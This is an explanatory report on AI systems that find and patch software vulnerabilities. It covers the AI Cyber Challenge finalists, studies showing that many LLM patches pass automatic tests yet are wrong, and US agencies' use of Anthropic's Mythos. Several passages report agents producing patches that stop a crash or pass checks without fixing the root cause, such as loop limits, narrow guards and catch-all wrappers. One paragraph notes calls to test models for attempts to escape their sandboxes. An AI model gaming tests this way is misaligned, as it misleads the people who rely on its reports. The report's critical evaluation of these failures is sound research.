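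Buttercup used cheaper models but still spent $21,100 on them in the final, more than half its total spending, compared with $11,500 for RoboDuck. Both systems stopped making progress partway through the contest, so these totals do not show which design would be cheaper for the same amount of work.

RoboDuck gave its agents more freedom to choose the next step, a design that Theori expected to improve automatically as models improved. The agents' tools were still narrow. An agent could look up a function, for example, but could not run arbitrary commands. Trail of Bits described these limits as a way to keep the agents on task. Theori reports that the main problems it had to fix were in the supporting software that scheduled jobs, built programs and moved files, rather than in the agents' basic approach.

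Nobody has tested the three designs with the same models and budget while changing one component at a time, so it is unclear which one uses a language model best. Zhang and colleagues considered such an experiment too expensive for their study.

### What the models added to fuzzing

Zhang and colleagues' comparison with plain fuzzing gives a better idea of what the models contributed. They ran the fuzzer for up to six hours on each harness that could reach a planted flaw, using 16 processor cores per harness. They did this three times and counted every flaw found in any run.

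| Planted flaws | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by plain fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the finalists | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Plain fuzzing found three-quarters of the flaws in C but only 17% of those in Java. Java programs often required structured input, such as XML documents, and their ready-made example inputs were worse than those for C. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

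Fifteen of the 22 flaws that only the finalists found were in tasks with a recent change. A language model could examine the changed lines and work out an input that would reach them. In some cases it had to work out which function the program would call when that was decided only at run time. Atlantis and 42-b3yond-6ug also had fuzzers that could target changed code without a language model, but these found no flaw in this group that the other teams had missed.

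Some flaws could be triggered only by an input with a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF containing a form. A model could learn the format from the program's source code and write a script to produce a valid file. In other cases, the faulty code ran only if the input matched a text pattern, satisfied a calculation or had the right content after decompression. A fuzzer, which changes inputs at random, gets few clues about how close it is to meeting such a condition, while a model can work out from the code what input is needed.

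The contest scores fit this explanation. RoboDuck earned the most points for proofs in Java. 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on fuzzing, came second for proofs in C but fifth in Java. The scores are only supporting evidence because crashes and speed also affected them.

The figure of 22 is also approximate. The laboratory fuzzer had the advantage of running only on useful harnesses, without the failures that affected the full systems, but it might have found more flaws with a longer run or better example inputs. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models mainly because several teams had added little else to basic fuzzing.

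### Flaws that the systems missed

Two of the seven flaws that nobody found were in the data-transfer tool curl. To trigger them, a system had to carry an input correctly through several cryptographic steps, and the models' mistakes accumulated. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting ordinary tools check these calculations.

The other five were in PDFBox, where one harness led to six planted flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. Different hangs produced almost identical reports, so the systems treated them as duplicates. One hang was also so easy to trigger that it kept stopping the fuzzer before it reached code deeper in the program. A system could have patched that hang temporarily and continued, but no team tried this.

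The seven finalists together missed only two of the 34 flaws that plain fuzzing could find. Individual teams missed many more, usually for practical reasons such as the Wireshark build, which may have stopped two leading systems. Detecting a flaw in the video decoder dav1d required a sanitizer that detects arithmetic overflows. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.

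The network tool shadowsocks contained five separate flaws in one function. Some systems counted them as a single flaw because their crash reports differed only by line number. But the mistake was the same in all five places, so three systems wrote patches that also fixed flaws they had never proved.

Some flaws were hard to repair even with a proof. Seven of the Java flaws, including four infinite loops, were not repaired by any of the finalists or laboratory agents. A crash usually gives the model a stack trace to start from, but a program that never finishes gives it much less information about where the mistake is.

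### How much support newer models need

In February 2026, Team Atlanta members at Georgia Tech tested whether ordinary coding agents could repair the contest's 63 planted flaws. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports results for ten combinations of coding tool and model, all with default settings. Each agent received the code, a crashing input and the crash report, and had up to three attempts. The researchers then checked the patches by hand. The best agents repaired about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36. In the earlier laboratory test, Claude Code with a 2025 model had repaired 33.

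The seven finalists together repaired 43 of these flaws, and a single off-the-shelf agent could repair about as many. The agents had an easier task, because the finalists first had to find each flaw. The choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of coding tool. But each combination of model and tool ran only once, so differences of a few patches may be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also tested a general coding agent, Claude Code, on 19 Java flaws from the contest. They gave it a proof of each flaw and the code change that had introduced it. Claude Code repaired 16, while the best of their specialised systems, a group of agents using GPT-5, repaired 13. Claude Code was slower, and it was more expensive to run because it processed much more text. It uses Anthropic's models, so the difference in repairs may be partly due to the model rather than the system's design. The comparison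 also relied on automatic tests to decide whether a patch was correct.

Specialised software can still help. *Prism* (2026) describes a system with several teams of agents, based on one of the patching agents in Atlantis. The system repaired 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, beating the systems it was compared with by 27 to 70 percentage points. It fixed 13 of the 21 flaws for which the code needing repair did not appear in the stack trace. Its advantage may come partly from searching for the right code. Xu and colleagues' agents had less need for such a search because the change that had introduced the flaw was already known.

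In the 2024 semifinal, Team Atlanta's basic patching agent tried to repair Nginx without two definitions from elsewhere in the program, and only 5 of its 20 patches compiled. When the team supplied the definitions, 18 of 20 did. A newer agent may find such definitions by itself, in which case the engineers no longer need to build a special tool to find them.

These 2026 tests all began with a known flaw, so they do not show how much support a newer model needs to find a flaw. Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in early 2026, as strikingly good at both finding and repairing flaws. They expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but would keep conventional tools alongside them because models still hallucinate and give different answers from run to run.

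## Can a patch pass every automatic test and still be wrong?

Yes, and it happens often. Zhang and colleagues reviewed patches that had passed every automatic check in their laboratory, and judged 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of another's to be wrong. They call these patches semantically incorrect, meaning that they leave the real defect in place or break something else.

### What the checks establish

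Rebuilding the program shows that the patched code still compiles. Replaying the input that exposed the defect shows that this input is now harmless, and running the project's own tests shows that whatever they cover still works. A patch can pass all three checks and still fail on a different input that reaches the same defect, or break a function that no test covers.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from PHP, a programming language used for websites. Its range function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints, crashed when the endpoints were the number 9.9 and an empty list. PHP's developers corrected the condition that decided whether to treat the endpoints as text. Another plausible patch adds a check just before the crash and reports an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the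 crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the second rejects a number paired with a numeral stored as text, which PHP should accept. The test that the developers added with their own patch exposes the mistake.

A patch can stop a crash without fixing the bug. Team Atlanta gives the example of wrapping a Java program's entry points in code that catches every error. The team therefore calls a patch that passes the replay only "likely correct". Its paper, *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching*, distinguishes plausibility, which software can check, from correctness, which it cannot fully verify.

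Passing a test is also weaker evidence if the agent could see the result while it worked, because an agent that receives the error messages can keep revising its patch until they stop. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of 39 benchmarks and evaluations, therefore separates the checks available during the repair from evidence held back for the final assessment.

### What human reviewers found

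The two agents in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory test were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, one of the patching agents in Atlantis. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and worked from the organisers' proofs of the 63 planted flaws. The researchers ran each agent three times per flaw, and at least two security experts cross-checked the verdicts on the patches.

Of the 53 Claude Code results that passed every automatic check, 20 (37.7%) were wrong, as were 26 of 57 (45.6%) for MultiRetrieval. These totals seem to count flaws rather than individual patches, because the 20 wrong results and the 33 flaws Claude Code repaired correctly add up to 53. If one good run out of three was enough for a flaw to count as repaired, the error rate for a single run would be higher than these percentages.

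The reviewers found five kinds of error:

- **Wrong root cause.** Some flaws in the PDF library PDFBox made the program loop forever. Agents put a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the faulty loop as it was.
- **Incomplete fix.** Another PDFBox flaw let a document direct the program's XML parser to outside files or addresses. One patch tightened the parser's settings but omitted a critical one.
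- **Changed behaviour.** A patch to the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels, which the patch mishandled.
- **New bug.** In the network tool shadowsocks, a patch added an unnecessary instruction to leave a block of code early, so part of the encoding logic could never run.
- **Missing domain knowledge.** A network packet states its own length, but an attacker can write any number there. Some patches to the network analyser Wireshark relied on this stated length where they needed a verified one.

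The agents did well on simple flaws, where the crash report pointed to the cause and the repair was familiar, such as adding a missing check on input size. An agency's error rate would therefore depend partly on how many of its flaws were this simple.

### How accurate the finalists' patches were

Zhang and colleagues report the contest scoring system's own accuracy figures for the seven finalists and the number of patches that counted.

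| Team | Patches counted | Accurate | Could submit patches without a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% | No |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% | No |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% | Yes |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% | Yes |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | No |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% | No |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% | Yes |

Shellphish's perfect score comes from only 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to strict filtering and to which flaws the team happened to patch. Fuzzing Brain's and Theori's low scores come mostly from bursts of bad patches on one or two tasks, probably because both systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

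Zhang and colleagues also compare the error rates of Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, 16% and 21%, with the 38% and 46% found in the laboratory. This comparison favours the finalists, because the contest's accuracy figures rest on automatic tests and leave out patches that built but failed the functional tests, whereas people read the patches in the laboratory. Human reviewers might have rejected some of the patches that the contest counted as accurate.

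According to the study, the more accurate systems tended to use at least one of three extra checks: testing a patch against several proofs of the same flaw, fuzzing the patched program, or having a language model criticise the patch. Shellphish did all three, with up to 20 proofs per flaw and five minutes of fuzzing. Atlantis wrote each patch using one proof, then tested it against all the proofs it had. It also asked a model whether the patch dealt with the root cause. Buttercup, the Trail of Bits system, used up to 15 proofs for each type of sanitizer.

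These checks do not fully explain the ranking. Theori also tested its patches against every proof it had, and Fuzzing Brain used model review and 25 seconds of fuzzing on patches for unproven flaws. The clearest difference, shown in the last column of the table, is whether a system could submit a patch without a proof. The three systems that could were all below 35%, and the other four were at 75% or higher. With only seven systems and so many errors concentrated in a few tasks, this is only suggestive, but it fits the obvious explanation that a system without a crashing input has little to test its patch against.

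### Have newer models reduced the error rate?

When researchers have repeated a test of AI-written patches, some wrong patches have still passed the automatic checks. In Team Atlanta's February 2026 test of newer coding agents, about 20% of the patches that passed these checks were wrong for the best combinations of model and tool, and about 40% were wrong for the worst. The figure for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 38%.

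Le and colleagues ran three generations of Claude on 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. They then checked the patches with tests the models had not seen, which each project's developers had written for their own repair. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 213 harder tasks.

| Test | Model | Crash-stopping patches that failed stronger checks |
|---|---|---|
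| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 44% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, in the coding tool Codex | 39% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, in Claude Code | 42% |

In Le and colleagues' test, the share of misleading patches fell by a quarter, but the newest model stopped more crashes, so their number fell only from 38 to 33. The projects' older tests did little to expose these patches, because about 95% of cases passed those tests whichever model wrote the patch. A developer's test can be too strict and accept only one of several valid behaviours, so some of the failures may be reasonable repairs that the maintainers would have written differently.

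For *PatchBench*, Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose proper repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report. They counted a patch as apparently successful if it stopped one known input from causing the crash, even if it failed the project's tests. The higher rates they found therefore do not mean that models got worse. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 97% of tasks but passed all the stronger checks in only 59%. With a budget of $25 per task instead of $5, it passed them all in about 61%.

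An agent's patch for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows how the newer models go wrong. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list, but in one situation it packed them one argument too late. The program crashed later, when it tried to read a list that wasn't there. The agent added a check at the point of the crash but did not correct the compiler. Similar calls elsewhere could still crash, and if the first argument happened to be a list, the program silently treated it as the whole set of arguments.

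Of the 81 GPT-5.6 Sol patches in *PatchBench* that stopped the known input but failed the stronger checks, 41 relied on a safeguard that was placed near the crash and was too narrow. The most common problem among the 145 wrong patches in Team Atlanta's review was changed behaviour (55 patches), followed by treating a symptom (38) and using a safeguard that was too weak (28).

Models may also do better on old, public flaws than they would on an agency's undiscovered ones. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an earlier benchmark of public flaws closely resembled the developers' published repairs. This suggests that the models had memorised some of those repairs, although nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. For *PatchBench*, the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code, and the share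 of near-copies fell almost to zero.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* reports a much lower success rate, with only 26% of patches removing the flaw without side effects. The figure rose to 31% when the models received carefully vetted guidance and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the repair. According to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, 1Password, which sells security software, evaluated more than 6,000 patches, but for only six flaws. Its percentages include patches that would have failed ordinary tests, so they are not comparable with the other figures. Even so, a mistaken bug report could halve an agency's chance of getting a good patch.

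The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models, which may have a lower error rate.

### Stronger ways to check a patch

Testing against more crashing inputs catches incomplete repairs, but it would not have caught libavif's wrong colours, because nothing crashed. Shen and colleagues therefore also ran harmless inputs through the patched program and compared its output with that of a correctly repaired version. Without this comparison, the agents' success rates would have been 8 percentage points higher on average. The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that all were wrong.

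About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the root cause in place, even though a correctly repaired version was available for comparison. An agency patching a new flaw has no such version. It can compare the patched program with the original, but a good patch sometimes has to change the output.

A system can also test its own patch by attacking it. *P2Patch* (2026) describes one that searches the patched program for other ways to trigger the same flaw. Every later version of the patch must also block each one the system confirms.

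Another method is to have several agents write patches and let a model choose among those that pass the tests, which can only help if at least one of them is right. In Team Atlanta's experiment, the model's choices were almost always better than the patches of any single agent. Three candidates worked about as well as ten. The team thinks comparing a clean repair with a convoluted one makes the better patch easier to recognise.

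Models are less dependable when they review a single patch. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested them on 55 plausible but wrong patches for Django, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 18 of the patches at its lowest effort setting and 30 at its highest. Many reviews by the study's three Claude models described the defect correctly but still approved the patch. An agency that uses a model as a reviewer should therefore read the model's comments as well as its verdict.

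*Patch correctness in automated program repair* warns that adding a strict test can lead to the rejection of a valid repair that differs from the expected one. Le and colleagues describe a correct patch that the scoring software marked as failed because the agent had sensibly added its own test to the same file as the developers' test, and the two edits clashed.

### What this means for 100 patches

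If an agency accepted 100 patches because they passed the usual automatic tests, about 20 would be wrong at the lowest error rate in Team Atlanta's 2026 review, 38 at Claude Code's earlier rate and 46 at MultiRetrieval's. Even at the lowest rate, the chance that any ten of the patches are all correct is about 11%, assuming errors are independent.

A model reviewer could remove some of the bad patches. If it caught wrong security patches at the same rate as Opus 5.5 caught wrong Django patches, about 17 of 38 bad patches would remain. It would probably reject some good patches too.

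Human review takes much longer. The manual review in Zhang and colleagues' study took two person-weeks, or about 80 hours. If the reviewers read one patch for each of the 110 results that passed the automatic checks, they spent about 44 minutes on each. If they read patches from all three runs, up to 330 in total, the average was closer to 15 minutes. At those speeds, reviewing 100 patches would take between 24 and 73 hours. An agency's staff might well need longer, because the researchers had the organisers' information about each flaw.

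The finalists' systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, so careful review could take nearly as long as the repair. The systems can work on many patches at once, but an agency has a fixed number of people who know the code. Reviewers also sometimes disagree, and Team Atlanta's could not settle whether four of the patches were correct.

### Whether to ship an imperfect patch

The argument for patching quickly is that an unpatched flaw is dangerous too. DARPA describes current methods of finding and repairing flaws as slow, expensive and dependent on too few people, while attackers are also using AI. Shen and colleagues cite figures from Google's Project Zero showing that software suppliers took an average of 52 days to fix a vulnerability in 2021. The backlog has since grown. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reported 97 repairs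 for 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers by May 2026. A patch that blocks the one attack criminals are using can be worth installing even if it handles some unusual input badly.

Le and colleagues argue the opposite: a patch that stops the proof from working but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the underlying flaw. Their argument is convincing when people treat the patch as final. The flaw then disappears from the list of open problems, but attackers may still be able to reach it another way, and the published patch shows them where to look.

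That argument is less convincing for a temporary patch. An agency can install one during an attack, keep the flaw listed as open, and replace the patch once a maintainer has repaired the cause. Whether this is safe depends largely on what the patch might break. If it makes a program reject a valid file, users will notice and complain. But if a patch to medical imaging software altered the edges of a scan, as the libavif patch did with ordinary pictures, a doctor might have no reason to suspect it.

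## How do agencies run frontier models on government software?

From late 2023 to early 2024, before the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, CISA ran a pilot under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 to learn whether security products that use AI detect vulnerabilities better than products that don't. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* describes how staff tried the products during security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment. They concentrated on newer products, such as those built on language models, and chose a task with a testable definition of accuracy.

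CISA concluded that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools. In some cases analysts needed substantial time to learn a product, and the improvement could be negligible. Some tools also behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to troubleshoot. CISA doesn't name the products, give detection rates or say how often these problems occurred.

All the products were available by the end of 2023, so the findings are a poor guide to models released since. The design is still useful, because CISA compared AI with the non-AI alternative on a task whose answers could be checked. The public accounts of agencies' later work with frontier models contain no figures from such a comparison.

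### What became of the contest's systems

The AI Cyber Challenge produced tools that agencies can inspect, run and change without paying the teams that built them. Four of the seven finalists published their code on 8 August 2025, when DARPA announced the winner, and DARPA has since confirmed that all seven systems are open source. DARPA and ARPA-H also added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrate their technology into real software for critical infrastructure, which ARPA-H says includes hospital systems. Divided equally, that would be $200,000 a team, which is modest for the work of integrating experimental software into a hospital's systems.

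The teams wrote these systems for the contest's cloud, task server and ready-made harnesses, so an agency would have to supply equivalents to run one on its own code. The OSS-CRS project aims to make that easier.

According to *AIxCC challenge impact on open source security*, a summary on the programming news site daily.dev, OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain have both continued to find vulnerabilities since the contest. FuzzingBrain, from the team that finished fourth, has found 62 across 26 projects. Fewer than a quarter of that team's patches in the contest were accurate, and the later count includes only vulnerabilities found, so it does not show that the system's repairs have improved.

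The Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that had advised the contest's organisers, has formed a group to host and develop the tools. It wants to give open-source maintainers low-cost, automated help. daily.dev also reports that the contest found 27 real flaws, while DARPA counted 18 and Zhang and colleagues counted 25. Two outside organisations, OSTIF and Ada Logics, handled verification and disclosure.

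This follow-up work mainly helps open-source projects, and agencies benefit when they use the repaired components. The reports from 2026 on the government's own code are mostly about Mythos.

### Which agencies got Mythos, and when

By mid-April 2026 Anthropic had given an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, though it named only 12 of them. The company considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a general release, and wanted these organisations to secure their own systems first.

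Civilian agencies asked whether they could have Mythos too. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, replied by email that the government was working with model suppliers and intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". Bloomberg reported the email on 16 April. A day later, a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that OMB had no policy process under way on the matter (*OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*). The email is the firmest evidence from this period because reporters at two news organisations saw it, but it described only a possibility.

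Some agencies wanted Mythos for more than protecting their own computers. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electric grid and the financial system. Mythos could help them find where companies and local governments were open to attack, as Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) explains.

Two sources told Axios on 19 April that the NSA already had Mythos, even though its parent, the Defense Department, was trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk". One of them said use was also spreading elsewhere in the department. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing Mythos too, though its job is to evaluate models.

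Two sources told Axios later that week that CISA did not have access. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, had just told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether the turmoil at CISA had delayed its access. In CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026), Barbaccia called the model promising but warned that laboratory results and live networks are very different.

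In June, officials discussed making CISA the hub for Mythos scans across federal agencies, according to three sources in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026). A US official and a second person, both anonymous, confirmed in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (17 June) that CISA had received the model at about that time. They described the access as "full", which suggests that CISA did not get the "modified version" mentioned in Barbaccia's email, though neither addressed the point.

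The same official said that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, had not set clear parameters for CISA's use of the model. Without them, it is unclear which systems CISA may scan, what the model may do on a live network, and who receives the results. Federal technology leaders had already complained privately that the office had not briefed them properly on using Mythos. A person quoted earlier by Defense One (2026) warned that access was "not some magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to validate each flaw and decide how to respond.

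### What CISA and the NSA do with the model

Reuters reported on 6 July, citing three anonymous sources, that CISA was using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code (Satter, *Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). CISA has not confirmed this. According to the article, a CISA representative told the reporter in June that he would check whether there was anything to share, but did not answer further emails. Anthropic also did not respond to questions.

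If CISA first received Mythos around 10 June, it had used the model for less than four weeks when that story appeared. That gave a small team little time to confirm the "large number" of vulnerabilities in the story, so some of them may have been unconfirmed reports. The sources did not elaborate.

CISA's team was scanning code repositories, where programmers keep source code, but the June discussions had been about scanning agencies' networks. A model reading a repository can find a mistake in a function that no running system uses. A network scan examines systems as an agency has installed them, so it can find an old version or an insecure setting that the source code would not reveal. A clean result from one scan is therefore weak evidence about what the other would find.

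It is also unclear whether government staff or outside suppliers wrote the code CISA is scanning, a question Bronwen Aker of the testing company Black Hills Information Security raised in *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026). An agency can fix its own software, but it usually depends on the supplier to fix commercial software, and other customers of that supplier may have the same flaw.

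Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, supported the audit in the same article. He had seen federal systems running code that had gone a decade without a serious security review, and he expected Mythos to review it in hours instead of months. The best argument for using the model, even if many of its reports turn out to be wrong, is that old code may otherwise get no review at all. But Krell also expected developers' AI coding tools to introduce new flaws as quickly as agencies removed old ones. Neither he nor Aker claimed to have seen the audit's results. Tarre calls the audit a pilot, a word that Reuters did not use, and there is no public sign of the end date or evaluation that a pilot would normally have.

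The NSA tested Mythos on Microsoft's software and compared the process with its other tools, according to Curry (2026), in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The model's speed and efficiency impressed the agency in early trials. A comparison with existing tools is the right kind of test, but the reports contain no numbers, so we cannot tell whether Mythos found flaws that the other tools had missed or found the same ones faster.

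A flaw in widely used software can also help the NSA spy on foreign computer systems, so the agency's interest in finding flaws is not purely defensive. How much safer its findings would make software depends on how many flaws it reports for repair. Anthropic's engineers have worked directly with NSA officials to build custom applications, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, which adds that it is unclear whether the agency uses Mythos in live operations. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* relays a *Financial Times* report that about six of the engineers work inside the agency.

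### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and that it had taken hours, not weeks. Warner attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

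Finding a software flaw is different from exploiting it. Suppose that an agency's records system has a flaw in the code that reads uploaded files. A model might find that the code never checks a file's length, and prove the flaw by writing a file that crashes the program. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must first be able to upload a file to that system. The file must then make the program do something useful to the attacker, such as run a command, not just crash. Other protections may block the command. Even if it runs, the attacker may control only a computer with no secret records on it, and must find a way from there to one that has some.

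Chris Traynor, a penetration tester at Black Hills whom Tarre quotes, says most issues found in code reviews can be exploited only under very specific conditions. The program has to use the faulty function, and the attacker has to be able to reach it. Traynor expects AI to find flaws too complex for older tools, but points out that this complexity can also make them harder to exploit.

Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so an outside attacker would also need a way in, which testers may already have. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the incident was a test the agencies had agreed to. Social media users later circulated Warner's remark without mentioning that he made it while arguing that developers should have to submit their most advanced models for testing before release.

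The official's account does not refute Warner's, because the official did not rule out that Mythos or the human testers exploited some of the flaws later, and Warner may have heard details that remain secret. Anthropic says Mythos can find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, so a break-in is plausible. But Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, the official was anonymous, and the NSA declined to comment. Together, the two accounts support the narrower claim that Mythos found at least some vulnerabilities in sensitive government systems within hours during an authorised test. They don't show how many systems the test covered, so "almost all" is impossible to check.

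In a June letter to the government, more than 100 security specialists and executives called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". They had a reason to play down the danger, because they wanted the administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. But many also said they regularly used other models for security audits, which is relevant experience.

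### Other suppliers and other countries

While the White House was negotiating over Mythos in April, OpenAI was offering a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to federal, state and foreign government offices, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The report does not name a state that was using the model on its own code.

In September Microsoft brought MDASH, its tool for finding vulnerabilities, to its government cloud, where selected agencies and partners can preview it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*). MDASH uses teams of AI agents to find flaws and then test whether attackers could exploit them. If this testing works well, it would deal with part of Traynor's objection, because staff could start with the flaws that attackers can use. A tool that attempts attacks also needs tighter limits than one that only reads code,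 since a successful attack on a live system can interrupt a public service.

Even less is public about Britain. Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts had said they have access to Mythos through the country's AI Security Institute. This does not show whether anyone has used the model to scan British government software. By June, Anthropic had also extended Project Glasswing to partners in other countries.

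According to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the White House had by the autumn set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI models find, which CISA helps to run. In an October letter, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make more use of AI for defence. They also called on agencies to test models more rigorously, including for attempts to escape the isolated environments where they run (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

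### What an outsider would need to judge the work

No figures from CISA's audit had become public by early December 2026, five months after Reuters reported the audit. The organiser of the AI Cyber Challenge has published much more about that programme.

| | AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | CISA's code audit, 2026 | Tests on classified systems, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software examined | 24 named projects in the scored tasks | Unknown amount of government code | Unknown number of systems |
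| Flaws found | 54 of 63 planted flaws, and at least 18 real ones | "A large number", from two anonymous sources | "Certain vulnerabilities", from one anonymous official |
| Severity | Possible to assess from the published flaws | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who checked the findings | Organisers, outside specialists and maintainers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Flaws missed | 9 of the planted flaws | Unknown | Unknown |

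"A large number of vulnerabilities" could describe very different results. Suppose a scan produces 2,000 reports. If reviewers confirm 1,500 and an attacker could reach 300 of those, the scan has uncovered a serious problem. If they confirm 200 and an attacker could reach 5, the scan may still have been worthwhile, but most of the effort went into ruling out false alarms. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, told Tarre that the real test was whether the output "helps prioritize action or just expands the backlog".

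CISA could estimate how many reports are genuine from a random sample of 100. Reviewers who had not run the scan could check the sample and publish the share they confirmed and the severity of the confirmed flaws. Knowing who the reviewers were would also help, because a team that has championed a tool may judge its output generously.

Missed flaws are harder to count, but CISA could use the contest's method and plant some in a private copy of the code. If specialists planted 50 and the model found 40, its estimated detection rate for flaws of that kind would be about 80%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 67% to 89%. The agency could run its older tools on the same copy to see what the model added. It would need to run the model several times, and outsiders would need to know which version of Mythos it had used, since Anthropic has replaced Mythos Preview with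 newer models.

CISA has a good reason to keep some details of the audit secret. Describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and even naming a badly affected system could show them where to look. Publishing totals for the whole audit carries much less risk. An auditor with the right clearance, such as GAO, could examine the detailed findings privately and publish only the totals, the confirmation rate and the method.

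## Who checks and fixes the flaws that models report?

People outside the organisation that ran the model do most of the checking and fixing. Security firms check whether a reported flaw is real, and the software's maintainers write the repair. CISA has published no figures on these checks and repairs for government code, but Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the flaws its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and maintainers had released patches for 629.

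### From a model's report to a repaired system

One flaw on Anthropic's list is in DHIS2, open-source software that health ministries in many countries use to manage health data. DHIS2 copied a column name from a user's filter into a database query without the quotation marks that stop a database from treating text as a command, so an attacker could insert commands into the query. Several people or groups have to deal with a flaw like this before it is gone from a ministry's computers.

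| Stage | Who does the work | Flaws at this stage by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaw found | Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Checked | Six outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | The same firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | The firms (1,862) or Anthropic directly (3,225) | 5,087 |
| Report acknowledged | Maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patch released | Maintainers | 629 |
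| Patch installed | Everyone who runs the software | Unknown |

To check a possible flaw, a firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real bug, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the possible flaws they examined, including bugs already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the firms examined only about 17% of the possible flaws, so the rate doesn't show how many of the rest are real bugs.

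More than half of the reports maintainers received had not been through this check. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and leaves maintainers to sort the results. The company was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

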